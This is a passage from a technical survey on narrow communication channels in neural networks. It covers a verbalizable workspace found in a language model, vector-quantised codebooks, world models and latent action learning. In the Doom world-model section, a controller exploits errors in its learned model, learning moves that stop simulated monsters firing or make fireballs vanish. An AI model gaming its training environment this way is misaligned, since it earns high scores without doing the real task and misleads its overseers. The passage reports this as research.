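Large language models may develop a similar workspace without a special memory. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such a workspace in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. At each position in the text, a transformer has one long vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The design doesn't reserve any part of that vector for shared messages.

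Gurnee and colleagues searched for the concepts that the model could put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the vector would affect the model's output at that position and later ones, and averaged the effect over a thousand prompts. This gives every token in the vocabulary a direction. Moving the vector along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to produce "spider" at some point. They call this calculation the Jacobian lens, and they call the set of vectors that can be built from a few such directions the J-space.

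The method selects directions for their effect on words, so their readability is less informative than the finding that the model also reasons with them. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8, and "spider" appeared in its middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component with "ant", the answer changed to 6. Such swaps produced the intended answer for 70% of 50 similar questions.

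They also tested whether other parts of the vector would work equally well. For 90 questions, they used a separate method to find the model's representation of the unspoken concept, then split it into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended 61% of the time. Swapping the much larger remainder worked 28% of the time, but only 6% when they also held the concept's J-space component at its original value, so most of the remainder's effect passed through the J-space.

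These interventions test causal use directly, and are a stronger test than the activation maps for the digit images. Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether many processes read the same message, as the theory requires. They replaced "France" with "China" and asked for the country's capital, language and continent, and all three answers changed to the ones for China. Over a wider set of 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The model may process small numbers by another route, or represent them in a form that doesn't correspond to single words.

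Much of the model's processing bypasses the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model processed a Spanish passage, it named French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Deleting the ten strongest J-space components at each position, across many layers, reduced accuracy to nearly zero on questions with an unspoken step. It had little effect on multiple-choice knowledge questions or on judging whether a text was positive or negative.

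The J-space is also small. About 25 of its directions were active at a time, and they explained at most 10% of the variance in any layer. Several directions can describe a single idea, so the number of separate ideas is lower still. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in the J-space at any point, and one or two in any layer. A list of animals, however, could bring nearly the whole category into the J-space, including animals the model hadn't read yet.

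The match with global workspace theory is only partial. Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separate specialist modules around the J-space, and information passes through the layers once instead of circulating as it does in the brain. They did find something like ignition when they fed the model a blend of two country names. The early layers represented the mixture in proportion, but the layers from about 38% of the way through settled sharply on one country. Dehaene and Naccache, who discussed the work with one of its authors while it was still changing, consider it a landmark for their field. They are less sure that the J-space's limits resemble those of the human workspace, because the model's arithmetic was only moderately impaired when it had to keep a concept active at the same time.

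The finding weakens the case that designers must impose a workspace to get one. The J-space was present before the model was trained as an assistant, so learning to predict text was enough to produce it. But the other 90% of the variance travels along the same route, and later layers can use it, so the J-space isn't a narrow channel in the sense used so far. A narrow channel would block that information, including whatever the model uses to continue a Spanish passage. We also can't tell from the experiment whether an imposed limit would help a smaller network or one trained on less data, which is where Goyal and colleagues found their gains.

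The model does have one narrow channel, at its output. A token from a vocabulary the size of Llama's carries at most 17 bits, and a language model can act only by producing tokens. When a line of reasoning needs more steps than the model has layers, the model has to write out intermediate results and read them back. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this may be why the model's shared representations take the form of words. If so, a limit on a network's output can shape the representations inside it, and a model that also produces images should develop a partly visual workspace.

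## Messages restricted to a fixed set of codes

A language model chooses its output from a fixed vocabulary. Designers can limit messages inside a network in the same way by restricting the sender to a codebook of learned vectors. Modules that share a codebook have a common vocabulary, and people can look up the situations in which each code occurs. Engineers also use codebooks for robot actions, and agents that learn to cooperate can invent their own codes.

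### How vector quantisation works

The usual method is vector quantisation. Suppose the sender in the table game computes the vector (0.9, 0.3), and the codebook contains (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The squared distance to the first code is 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10, and the squared distance to the second is 0.9² + 0.7² = 1.30. The other two codes are further away, so the receiver gets (1, 0). With four codes, the message carries at most 2 bits.

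Rounding makes the sender hard to train, because a slight change in its vector usually leaves the choice of code unchanged, so backpropagation provides no signal for improving it. Van den Oord and colleagues solved this with the straight-through estimator, which calculates how the vector that reached the receiver should change to lower the loss, then applies the same correction to the sender's vector, as if no rounding had happened. These corrections are biased, but *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* notes that they work well enough in practice.

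The approximation is only good while the sender's vector stays close to the chosen code. Training therefore adds two terms to the loss:

loss = task loss + ‖sg(s) − e‖² + β‖s − sg(e)‖²

In this loss, s is the sender's vector, e is the chosen code, and sg marks a value that training treats as fixed. The first added term moves the code towards the sender's vector. The second, the commitment loss, moves the sender's vector towards the code, usually with a smaller weight (van den Oord and colleagues set β to 0.25). Without this second term, the sender's vectors can grow without limit and training can fail, according to *Unsupervised speech representation learning using WaveNet autoencoders* (2019).

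### Codebook collapse

A code moves only when the sender chooses it, so a code that starts far from all the sender's vectors may stay there unused. When this happens to much of the codebook, the network uses only a few codes, a problem called codebook collapse. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026) describes it as a longstanding difficulty that can be worse with large codebooks. A network that uses only 32 of its 512 codes can send at most 5 bits per choice, instead of the 9 bits possible with all 512.

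*Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) traces collapse to a mismatch between the distributions of the sender's vectors and the codes, and adds a training term that aligns the two. A simpler remedy is to move unused codes to where the sender's recent outputs are. In *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026), these resets spread the choices over more codes and reduced the error in reconstructed images. Another option is to round each number in the vector separately to one of a few fixed levels, which *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) presents as an alternative to a learned codebook. Three numbers with eight levels each give 512 possible messages, without learned codes that could end up far from the sender's outputs.

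Using more codes doesn't necessarily make the messages more useful. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* points out that larger codebooks can improve reconstructed images but make generated ones worse, because a second network must predict codes from a larger vocabulary.

### How many bits the codes carry

Most designs cut the sender's vector into segments and choose a code for each. For example, a vector of 256 numbers of 32 bits each occupies 8,192 bits. If we cut it into eight segments of 32 numbers and choose one of 512 codes for each, the message carries at most 8 × 9 = 72 bits. A codebook that encoded the whole vector with a single choice would need 2⁷² entries, or nearly 5 × 10²¹, to offer as many different messages.

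A message of G segments, each holding one of L codes, carries at most G log₂ L bits. In the example, doubling the number of segments raises the limit from 72 to 144 bits, while doubling the number of codes raises it only to 80. These limits depend only on how many messages are possible, and *dNaViT* (2026), which uses segmented codes for images, cautions that they don't measure how much meaning the network keeps. The example's 72 bits are less than 1% of the storage, but eight times the 9 bits needed to locate the ball in one of the table game's 512 cells.

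### Codes between the parts of a network

In *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication in Structured Architectures Enhances Generalization* (2021), Liu, Lamb and colleagues restricted the messages between modules to a fixed set of codes in three kinds of network, leaving the rest of each design unchanged. All the modules in a network shared one codebook. *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication*, the preprint, gives the intuition that two people who have met different cats can still talk about cats because they share the word.

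The first kind was a graph network, in which every object in a picture has its own node and nodes exchange messages in pairs. Each node adds up the messages it receives, and Liu and colleagues rounded that sum to the nearest codes in a fixed set before the node used it. They trained the network to predict how five objects would move in a grid when pushed, then tested it with three objects and with two. The version with codes predicted significantly better in these new settings. It also better predicted the motion of three balls under the laws of mechanics when the test balls differed in size from those in training.

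They also tested prediction in eight Atari games, starting the test sequences from a different frame than in training. Higher scores are better. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the codes had no effect.

| Game | Without codes | With codes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 0.199 | 0.288 | 0.0002 |
| BankHeist | 0.822 | 0.846 | 0.00002 |
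| Berzerk | 0.608 | 0.623 | 0.066 |
| Boxing | 0.923 | 0.950 | 0.69 |
| DoubleDunk | 0.868 | 0.879 | 0.044 |
| MsPacman | 0.201 | 0.233 | 0.052 |
| Pong | 0.144 | 0.297 | 0.0004 |
| SpaceInvaders | 0.046 | 0.082 | 0.010 |

The average score rose in every game, and in Pong it doubled. Liu and colleagues describe six of the eight gains as statistically significant, but only five of the p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05, and only three gains would remain significant after the simplest correction for running eight tests. A different starting frame is also a fairly mild change, so the tests with fewer objects are better evidence of out-of-distribution generalisation.

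The second kind of network was a transformer in which they rounded the results of attention in the last two layers. On Sort-of-CLEVR, the dataset of simple pictures with questions that Goyal and colleagues also used, accuracy rose from 76% to 88% on questions about two objects and from 57% to 63% on questions about three. On questions about a single object, which need no comparison, it rose only from 97.75% to 98.75%. The test pictures were of the same kind as the training pictures, so these results measure ordinary generalisation.

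The third kind was recurrent independent mechanisms. With codes, they were significantly better at adding a series of numbers when the gap before the answer was longer or shorter than in training, and moderately better at recognising digits at new image resolutions.

### The argument from noise

Liu and colleagues support these results with a bound on the generalisation gap after training on n examples. With codes, and with probability 1 − δ, the gap is at most

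α √( (G ln L + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

where α is the largest possible loss. For continuous messages of m numbers, it is at most

α √( (m ln(4√(nm)) + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ) + ςR/√n

In the last term, R is the maximum length of a message and ς measures how strongly the rest of the network reacts to small changes in the message. The term disappears when messages are restricted to codes, because a disturbance too small to change which code is nearest never reaches the receiver.

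For 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and the earlier eight segments of 512 codes, the first bound is about 0.05α. With 256 continuous numbers, the second is about 0.34α before adding the noise term.

The bounds apply to the error from a single possible message, or from one small region of continuous messages. Eight segments that each take one of 512 codes allow 2⁷² messages, so the total error could be much larger. The bounds also apply only if new cases come from the same source as the training examples, so they can't explain success with fewer objects or balls of a different size.

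### Structure or resistance to noise

The gains could have two explanations. The codes might stand for relations, such as "blocked on the left", that the network can reuse in a new scene. Or rounding might remove small errors, so that the receiver still gets vectors like those it got in training, even in new situations.

Liu and colleagues have direct evidence for the second explanation. They trained an attention layer to pick a fixed vector from a set of random ones, and rounding made its output more robust to distractors that weren't in its training data. They didn't identify what the codes stood for in the main experiments, so the evidence for reusable relations is indirect.

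Resistance to noise may not fully explain the benefit of rounding, because the results also depended on where the rounding was applied. In the recurrent modules, rounding the inputs or the state updates improved on the ordinary network in the addition task, but rounding the exchanged messages worked much better. In the graph network, rounding each pair's message before the sum gave significantly worse and less consistent results than rounding the sum. A comparison with a noisy continuous channel that carries the same number of bits could test whether the limited vocabulary is what makes rounding the combined message helpful.

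The effect of capacity doesn't clearly show which explanation is right either. On Sort-of-CLEVR questions about two objects, accuracy was 80.5% with one segment, 88% with eight and 84% with 16. With one segment, results varied by about 7.5 points between runs, so the gain over the ordinary transformer is uncertain. In the tests with moving shapes, the codes helped over a wide range of segment numbers and codebook sizes. This slightly favours the noise explanation, because a benefit from matching the channel to the few variables in the scene would probably depend more on the number of bits.

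*Remember what you did?* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a robot whose action module receives a summary of what the robot has done so far. Giving the module this summary as continuous numbers hurt generalisation, because it could respond to the fine details of past movements. The designers therefore rounded the summary to the nearest code. This removes misleading detail but doesn't require the codes to mean anything to people.

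Other researchers design the codes to produce structure. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023) makes the message a grid in which every unit has its own small set of values, and combines this with strong regularisation. This relies on a conjecture that the simplest mapping from such a grid to the data will be close to the process that generated the data. *Tripod* (2024) fixes the values in advance and adds two further training pressures towards separate latent variables. Both methods add the kind of assumption that Locatello and colleagues proved necessary, so any structure that results shouldn't be credited to the narrow channel alone.

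### Codes whose number adapts to the input

Some pictures may need more codes than others, so in a follow-up, *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization*, Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2022) gave the network several codebooks with different numbers of segments (G) and codes (L). An attention mechanism picks one codebook for each message, and the loss includes a penalty of G ln L, which increases with capacity. They tried a flat version, which uses only the chosen codebook, and a hierarchical one, which passes the message through progressively coarser codebooks.

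They report that adaptive codes beat fixed ones in seven of eight prediction tasks (seven Atari games and the moving shapes). That count uses the better of the two adaptive versions in each task. Each version alone beat the fixed codes in six. In MsPacman, both adaptive versions scored much lower (0.054 and 0.057) than fixed codes (0.135) and continuous messages (0.152).

The follow-up also makes the first result look less dependable. In 2021, fixed codes improved results on BankHeist, MsPacman and the moving shapes. In the follow-up, they scored below continuous messages in BankHeist (0.371 against 0.397) and MsPacman, and matched them on the moving shapes. The margins of error are wide, and the experiments can't have been identical, because the BankHeist scores without codes differ by a factor of two between the papers. Still, the benefit of codes evidently depends on details of the setup.

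Adaptive codes also did better in tests with cooperating agents, but this may be because they could carry more information. The fixed version had one segment of 16 codes, or 4 bits per message, while the adaptive version could use anywhere from 4 to 32 bits.

The network also used fewer bits in the games it predicted poorly than in those it predicted well, the reverse of what one might expect. Liu and colleagues suggest that hard tasks may need stronger regularisation, or that training may have failed to find the right capacity for them. We can't tell which explanation is right from a correlation across eight tasks.

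### Whether people can read the codes

A sequence of codes is much easier to examine than a sequence of continuous vectors. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) argues that the codes provide a complete record of what passed through the bottleneck, so researchers can measure directly how each code relates to events in the world. Being able to inspect the codes does not guarantee that each one has a clear meaning.

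*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) tested this restriction by adding codebooks to existing transformers and training the models further. At each codebook, the network compares its activations with 10,000 codes, picks the k most similar and passes on their sum. The sum carries at most 14 bits when k is 1, 91 when k is 8 and 804 when k is 100, while a layer of 1,024 numbers stored at 16 bits each takes up 16,384 bits.

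They first trained a small transformer on sequences from an artificial system with 100 states, each written as two digits and followed by one of ten possible next states. The layers had 128 neurons, too few to give each combination of a state and the next digit its own neuron. With k = 1, many codes each responded to a single state. These codes identified states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neuron at the same recall.

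When the researchers replaced the code for one state with the code for another in all the feedforward layers, the network's predictions shifted almost entirely to those for the new state. Replacing the code in only one layer had much less effect, so the network stored the state in several layers.

But only 64% of the transitions this network generated were valid, compared with 97% for the ordinary transformer. Versions with more codes active at once recovered most of the lost accuracy, but their messages are harder to read. Codebook collapse was also severe, and no feedforward layer used more than 1,027 of the 10,000 codes. Starting with fewer codes still made accuracy worse, so spare codes seem to help during training.

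Codes were less specific in later layers, where one code often represented several states. Those states tended to lead to similar predictions, so the information bottleneck objective would merge them too. Such a code can work well and still confuse someone who expects it to represent a single state.

Tamkin and colleagues then trained two language models, one on children's stories and the other on Wikipedia articles. They found codes for months, years in the 2000s, names beginning with B, negative emotions and fire. They also compared codes with neurons, starting from codes that already seemed to follow a simple pattern. On average, these codes were over 30% more precise than the best neurons. The results show that some codes have a clear meaning, but the researchers don't report what share of all the codes do. The link between a code and its meaning was also sometimes indirect. For example,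 a code for fighting could respond to the word "the" next to "quarrel" but not to "quarrel" itself.

To test whether the codes causally affect what the model writes, the researchers switched on codes for a topic during generation. The share of texts from the Wikipedia model that mentioned football rose from 7.5% to 47.5% when 18 football codes replaced the active codes that matched the text least, and to 95% when football codes replaced all the active codes in the same codebooks. In the story model, switching on the codes for fire raised mentions of fire from 2.5% to 100%. The researchers counted mentions with a simple word search, so any text containing "game" counted as being about video games. The effects are still far too large to be an accident, at least for these selected topics.

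Each codebook could carry about 91 bits, but the Wikipedia model has 384 of them, one for each of the 16 attention heads in its 24 layers. Together they could carry about 35,000 bits at each position in the text. The feedforward layers in that version had no codebooks, and the residual stream stayed continuous, so someone who reads the codes sees only part of what later layers use. The restriction still reduced the share of next tokens predicted correctly from 50.5% to 46.7%, about the level of an ordinary model less than half the size.

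### Codes that protect earlier learning

A codebook can also limit what a network overwrites when its training data change. Networks that learn one set of categories and then another often lose the first, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Träuble, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck*, address it by giving every code two parts, a key that the sender matches and a value that the receiver gets:

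1. A network trained earlier, which no longer changes, turns the picture into a vector.
2. Fixed random projections turn that vector into many short ones, each with its own codebook.
3. Each short vector selects the nearest key, and the program looks up the value attached to it.
4. The receiver averages the values and converts the average into probabilities for the categories.

Before the task begins, the program uses unlabelled pictures to place the keys, then freezes them. During the task, each picture changes only the values whose keys it selects. If pictures of cats and lorries select different keys, training on lorries does not change the values for cats.

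The system trained on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, two categories at a time for 2,000 rounds each. It couldn't revisit earlier pictures and received no signal when the categories changed. Its final accuracy was 77.3%, compared with 71% for a rival method that used the same pretrained network and was based on a theory of human memory. With a stronger pretrained network, the system reached 91.3%. In both cases it did about as well as when it trained on all ten categories together, though an ordinary classifier may do better under that easier condition.

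The system succeeds because it stores what it learns about different categories in separate places, not because its messages are narrow. It had 256 codebooks with 4,096 pairs each, so a message could carry 3,072 bits, while naming one of ten categories takes only 3.3. Adding codebooks or pairs improved accuracy further. A tighter bottleneck would undermine the separation. With 256 or fewer pairs per codebook, accuracy began to differ between learning the categories in stages and learning them all together, probably because more categories had to share the same values.

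Resistance to noise is part of the theory behind the method. Träuble and colleagues prove that changing the pictures adds no error as long as every picture still selects the same keys. This depends on the pretrained network placing pictures of different categories far enough apart, so much of the useful structure exists before the codebook is added.

*Efficient Continual Learning for Small Language Models with a Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck* (2024) extends the test to text. It compares twelve versions of the design and reports consistent improvements in most settings and results comparable to methods built specifically for continual learning, provided that the keys are initialized suitably.

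## Compressed states passed from perception to control

A single frame in the table game shows where the ball is, but not how fast it is moving. A sender that compresses each frame separately can't send the controller the ball's velocity, however many codes it has. A system that acts on camera images therefore has to combine frames. One way is to use a world model, which learns to predict how a compressed state will change.

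### A world model with a very small controller

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built a car-racing agent from three modules. A vision module (a variational autoencoder) compressed each frame of 64 by 64 colour pixels into 32 numbers. A memory module, a recurrent network with 256 units, combined those numbers with the agent's action to predict the 32 numbers for the next frame. The controller received the current 32 numbers and the values of the memory's 256 units, and computed one weighted sum each for steering, accelerating and braking. It had 867 parameters, while the vision module had about 4.3 million and the memory about 420,000.

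The vision and memory modules learned from 10,000 recorded drives with random actions, without using the score. Only the controller learned from the score, through an evolutionary method that repeatedly varied its weights and favoured the versions that scored highest.

An agent solves this task if it averages at least 900 points over 100 random tracks. The full agent averaged 906, and the best earlier result was 838. When the controller received only the 32 numbers from the vision module, the car wobbled, missed sharp corners and averaged 632. A larger controller, with 1,443 parameters, averaged 788 using the same 32 numbers, so the memory's benefit didn't come just from adding parameters.

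These comparisons show that a learned prediction helps a controller. They are weaker evidence that narrow channels help, because the successful controller received nine times as many numbers as the one that wobbled. The earlier agents also differed in too many ways to show what compression contributed.

### A controller that exploited its model's errors

The second agent had to dodge fireballs in a version of the video game Doom. Its controller trained entirely on the memory module's predictions of the game, and Ha and Schmidhuber then tested it in the actual game. They varied how random the predictions were with a setting called temperature. The table gives the average number of steps survived, out of a possible 2,100.

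| Temperature | Inside the model | In the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the predicted monsters never fired, so almost any strategy worked inside the model. The controller trained there did slightly worse in the actual game than random movement, which survived 210 steps. In other early experiments, the controller learned movements that stopped the predicted monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller could read the memory's whole internal state, which made such errors in the model easier to find.

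More randomness made the errors harder to exploit. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller easily passed the 750 steps needed to solve the task, though its scores varied widely between games. A high score inside a learned model is therefore poor evidence that the model is accurate.

The vision module reproduced the unimportant brick pattern on Doom's walls, but in the racing game it lost road tiles that mattered for the task. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the module was trained without the reward, so nothing in its training indicated which details would be useful.

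According to *TaskSense* (2026), PlaNet introduced the recurrent state-space model, in which the network updates a compressed state from the previous state, the last action and the new frame. The Dreamer systems adopted this design and used imagined sequences of states to train both their controllers and their estimates of future reward. But they kept image reconstruction as the main training signal, so their states could include irrelevant scenery, which made the systems less reliable when the background was distracting.

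### Pixels, future states or decisions

Suppose the ball in the table game covers four of the frame's 4,096 pixels. A message that reproduces everything except the ball gets 99.9% of the pixels right but is useless to the controller. A designer can avoid this by changing what the message has to preserve.

One alternative is joint-embedding prediction, in which the network predicts the next compressed state instead of the next image. Camera noise is unpredictable, so a state that includes it is harder to predict, and training favours leaving it out. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues that this frees capacity for slower-changing and more useful factors, such as geometry and contact between objects, and reduces overfitting to texture and lighting.

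An encoder trained only to make its states predictable can avoid all prediction errors by giving every frame the same state, a loophole that Bengio noted and researchers call collapse. *JEDI* (Lim, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by treating the future state as a fixed target, so that training can't lower the error by moving the target towards the prediction. The encoder also learns more slowly than the predictor, and its states must support predictions of the reward and of whether the game has ended, which a constant state couldn't do.

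JEDI compresses each frame into 1,024 numbers, a twelfth as many as the frame contains. In tests on five Atari games, it did best when the task of predicting future states also trained the encoder. It did worst with states from a separately trained variational autoencoder, and adding image reconstruction to the full system slightly reduced performance. These comparisons suggest that the training target matters, but they don't measure how many bits the states carry. Lim and colleagues show that their objective resembles part of the information bottleneck objective, but they don't optimise all of it.

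A state can be predictable and still lead a controller to choose a bad action. Many planners choose the action whose predicted outcome is closest to a goal state. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *D-JEPA* that this action can turn out worse than one whose predicted outcome seemed further from the goal. In the table game, a paddle that just misses the ball may produce nearly the same state as one that just reaches it. To correct this, they use the results of executed actions to learn how the candidate outcomes should compare.

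The remaining choice is to preserve the information needed for optimal decisions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls a state that keeps this information "control sufficient". This is a weaker requirement than the one in Wentworth's theorem, where the summary must serve a rich range of games. *Compact but Moving* (2026) notes that a low-dimensional state may still lack the information needed to predict the relevant futures.

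### Measuring what a decision has lost

When a controller performs badly, its message may lack a necessary detail, or the controller may have failed to use it. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, divide the extra loss into three parts:

- The information gap is the loss that remains when the best possible controller gets the message instead of the full state.
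- The accessibility gap is the further loss from allowing only certain kinds of controller, such as linear ones.
- The fitting gap is the loss that remains because training didn't find the best controller of the allowed kind.

A message is decision sufficient if its information gap is zero. A larger or better-trained controller can't reduce that gap, so the only way to reduce it is to change the message.

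Li and Shen tested controllers that choose how a language model should respond to a request. Each controller receives selected features from a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs a model's activations from a small number of active features. They note that accurate reconstruction from the full set of features doesn't show what information the selected features preserve. In one example, two requests under the same policy produced the same values for a pair of on/off features. The table shows the loss for each response, based on human ratings.

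| Request | Ask for clarification | Refuse | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement, an accessible meeting and a referral | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.000 |
| Fabricated supporting documents | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |

With full information, the controller should assist with the first request and refuse the second, for an average loss of 0.05. If the messages are identical, it must treat both requests alike. Its best option is then to refuse both, which gives an average loss of 0.3125 and an information gap of 0.2625.

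Li and Shen chose this pair after seeing the data, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. Across 96 cases from policy areas they hadn't used to train the autoencoders' controllers, the gap was about 0.12 with one autoencoder and 0.11 with another. In an earlier sample of 80 cases, the gap was only about 0.035 with each. These controllers received only two on/off features and the policy text, so the results don't apply to richer messages.

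Comparing inputs in pairs is not enough to determine which of them can share a message. Suppose the paddle may go left or stay in one situation, go left or right in another, and stay or go right in a third. Any two of these situations have an acceptable action in common, but no action is acceptable in all three, so all three cannot share a message.

### How a code can become an action

A narrow channel can also help a network learn actions from videos that don't record them. A latent action model does this with two modules:

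1. The inverse module sees two successive frames and sends a short code.
2. The forward module sees the first frame and the code, and predicts the second frame.
3. Training adjusts both modules to reduce the prediction error.

Once the system has learned its codes, a small decoder can learn from a few labelled examples which motor command each code corresponds to.

In the table game, the forward module can predict most of the scene from the first frame, because the table and the wall don't move. With a few earlier frames, it can also predict where the ball will roll. It can't predict which way the player will move the paddle, so that is the most useful information for the code to convey. If the channel were wide enough, the inverse module could send the whole second frame.

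Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, analysed a linear version, in which the next observation is

o′ = o + q + ε

Here o is the current observation, q is the change caused by the action, and ε is every other change. If q and ε are unrelated to o, training is equivalent to principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which data vary most. If only the action changes the observation, and the code has at least as many numbers as the action, the code captures the action completely. Each number in the code may still be a mixture of the original controls, so a decoder has to separate them.

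The same analysis explains why the method can fail. Suppose camera shake changes the picture with a variance of 9 and the paddle changes it in an unrelated direction with a variance of 4. A two-number code can represent both changes, but a one-number code will represent the camera shake because that removes more of the prediction error. In this case, a tighter channel loses information about the action first.

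Zhang and colleagues also found that codes capture actions less well when the actions are predictable from what the player sees. If an expert always moves towards the ball, the forward module can predict the movement without using the code. Videos of more random behaviour are therefore better for learning actions.

### Distractors and the right target

*Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) tested this problem with simulated bodies that had to run, walk or hop while videos played in the background, the camera shook and the body's colour changed. LAPO, a model that many later systems build on, learned poor codes under these conditions.

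Restricting the codes to a codebook made them worse even without distractors. With distractors, removing the codebook hardly helped, but increasing the code from 128 to 8,192 numbers made a linear readout of the true actions about 2.5 times more accurate. The larger code and other changes together improved the readout eightfold. Nikulin and colleagues reason that a model that can't distinguish actions from noise should encode as much of the change as possible, so that a readout can find the actions later.

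This is strong evidence against assuming that a narrower code will be closer to an action. The wider code contained the actions but didn't isolate them, and agents trained on it performed only slightly better than agents trained directly on the few available action labels. Using those labels, which covered at most 2.5% of the data, while learning the codes improved the agents' performance more than fourfold on average.

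*Vision-Language Models Unlock Task-Centric Latent Actions* (2026) describes another experiment, which changed only the training target. Both modules still received frames with distractors, but the forward module had to predict a clean version of the next frame. The codes then captured actions about as well as when there were no distractors. Since the inputs were unchanged, the improvement must have come from changing what the code had to help predict.

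Real videos don't come with clean copies, but a designer can approximate them by masking out everything except the acting body. *Segment to Focus* (2026) reports that codes matched the true actions better when the training loss used such a mask to focus on the body. Masks from an existing image-segmentation model worked about as well as perfect ones. Clean copies and masks both supply information about which changes matter, and a narrow channel could not discover this here.

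### Actions in ordinary videos

Ordinary online videos are harder still, because they show many kinds of people, animals and objects with no common set of controls. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained on such videos with codes limited by noise, by sparsity (a penalty that keeps most of the numbers small) or by a codebook. When someone entered a room, the noisy and sparse codes let the forward module predict a recognisable person, though not the exact shirt colour, while the codebook version predicted something closer to a blob.

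The test for leakage used clips that joined the beginning of one video to the end of another. A code that contained the whole next frame would make the sudden change easy to predict. But the prediction error at least doubled for every kind of code, so none of them could simply copy the next frame, though the less restricted codes did carry a crude outline of the new scene.

Garrido and colleagues also inferred codes from one video, applied them to a second, inferred codes again from the result, and applied the new codes to the first. This round trip raised the prediction error by 13% with tightly limited noisy codes and by 34% with looser ones, but the looser codes still had the lower error afterward (0.26 against 0.34). The codebook version's error rose by only 3% at its tightest setting, but a small rise is weak evidence of a good code, because a code that carried no information would cause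 no rise at all.

The codes described movement at a particular place in the picture. When Garrido and colleagues applied the code for a man's movement to a video of two people, only the person in the matching position moved. The same kind of code made a flying ball stop and move left. Such codes transfer well between different objects, but they aren't action commands that a particular body can carry out.

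A command to move a robot's arm forward can shift the picture in different directions, depending on where the camera is. The network that translated robot commands into codes therefore also needed earlier frames as input, and without them it learned to output codes for no movement. When the network had these frames, the system planned arm movements about as well as V-JEPA 2-AC, a comparable model trained with real actions, but not as well as more specialised models. Codes of intermediate capacity generally worked best for control.

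Some newer systems represent camera movement separately. In *World Action Learning via Interaction-Centric Spectral Latent Guidance* (2026), one representation captures camera movement and another captures interaction with objects. On data from three video collections, readouts recovered camera movement well from the first representation but only weakly from the second, and the reverse was true for interaction.

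### Good control without faithful prediction

*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) examines whether systems that control well have learned how their environment behaves. The paper calls a world model faithful if its compressed state preserves the full physical state, and if predicting the next compressed state gives the same result as letting the environment change and then encoding the new state.

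To test the second condition, they gave each model a starting point and a recorded series of actions, and had it predict the later states without seeing further frames. They then compared these predictions with the states the model computed from the actual frames. Their measure, latent rollout consistency, is 100% if the two agree perfectly. A collapsed model could also score well, so they used readouts to check whether the states contained the true positions and velocities.

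They compared three systems:

- DreamerV3 reconstructs images and learns from reward.
- TD-MPC2 learns from reward without reconstructing images.
- LeWM learns only to predict its own future states, and a planner uses it afterwards.

The tests used a pendulum, a pole on a moving cart and a two-jointed arm. These are simple systems with known physics, which makes failures easier to interpret.

In the cart task, the controller has to swing the pole upright. When TD-MPC2 received exact positions and velocities, it scored 878 points, and its predictions were 83% consistent after 30 steps. When it received a single camera frame plus the correct velocities, it still scored 865, but its predictions were only 5% consistent after 30 steps. High reward therefore didn't require accurate long predictions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the system may use shortcuts specific to the task, or that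 its other networks may compensate for errors in the world model.

Accurate predictions didn't guarantee good control either. With three camera frames and the correct velocities, LeWM was 96% consistent after 30 steps but scored only 178, compared with 757 when it received the exact state. The paper attributes the lower score to the pole taking longer than 30 steps to swing up.

Velocity was one source of difficulty. Readouts usually recovered positions with errors of 0 to 7% of the chance level, but velocity errors were 3 to 22%, and clearly larger for models that learned from images. Supplying the velocities raised TD-MPC2's consistency after ten steps from 30% to 81%. It didn't help DreamerV3, perhaps because the part that predicts ahead couldn't use them directly.

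In another test, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider replaced the images with a reversible scrambling of the exact state. The scrambling removed no information, but LeWM solved the task only with zero or one layer of it and failed with two or three. A message can therefore contain everything a controller needs in a form that the rest of the system can't use.

These experiments show that success doesn't imply a faithful internal model. They don't test whether a narrower state would be more or less faithful, because they didn't vary the channel's width. The condition that the state preserve everything is also stricter than most controllers need. The evaluation used random actions, which may lead to situations that a trained controller rarely encounters.

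### Which layer a robot should read

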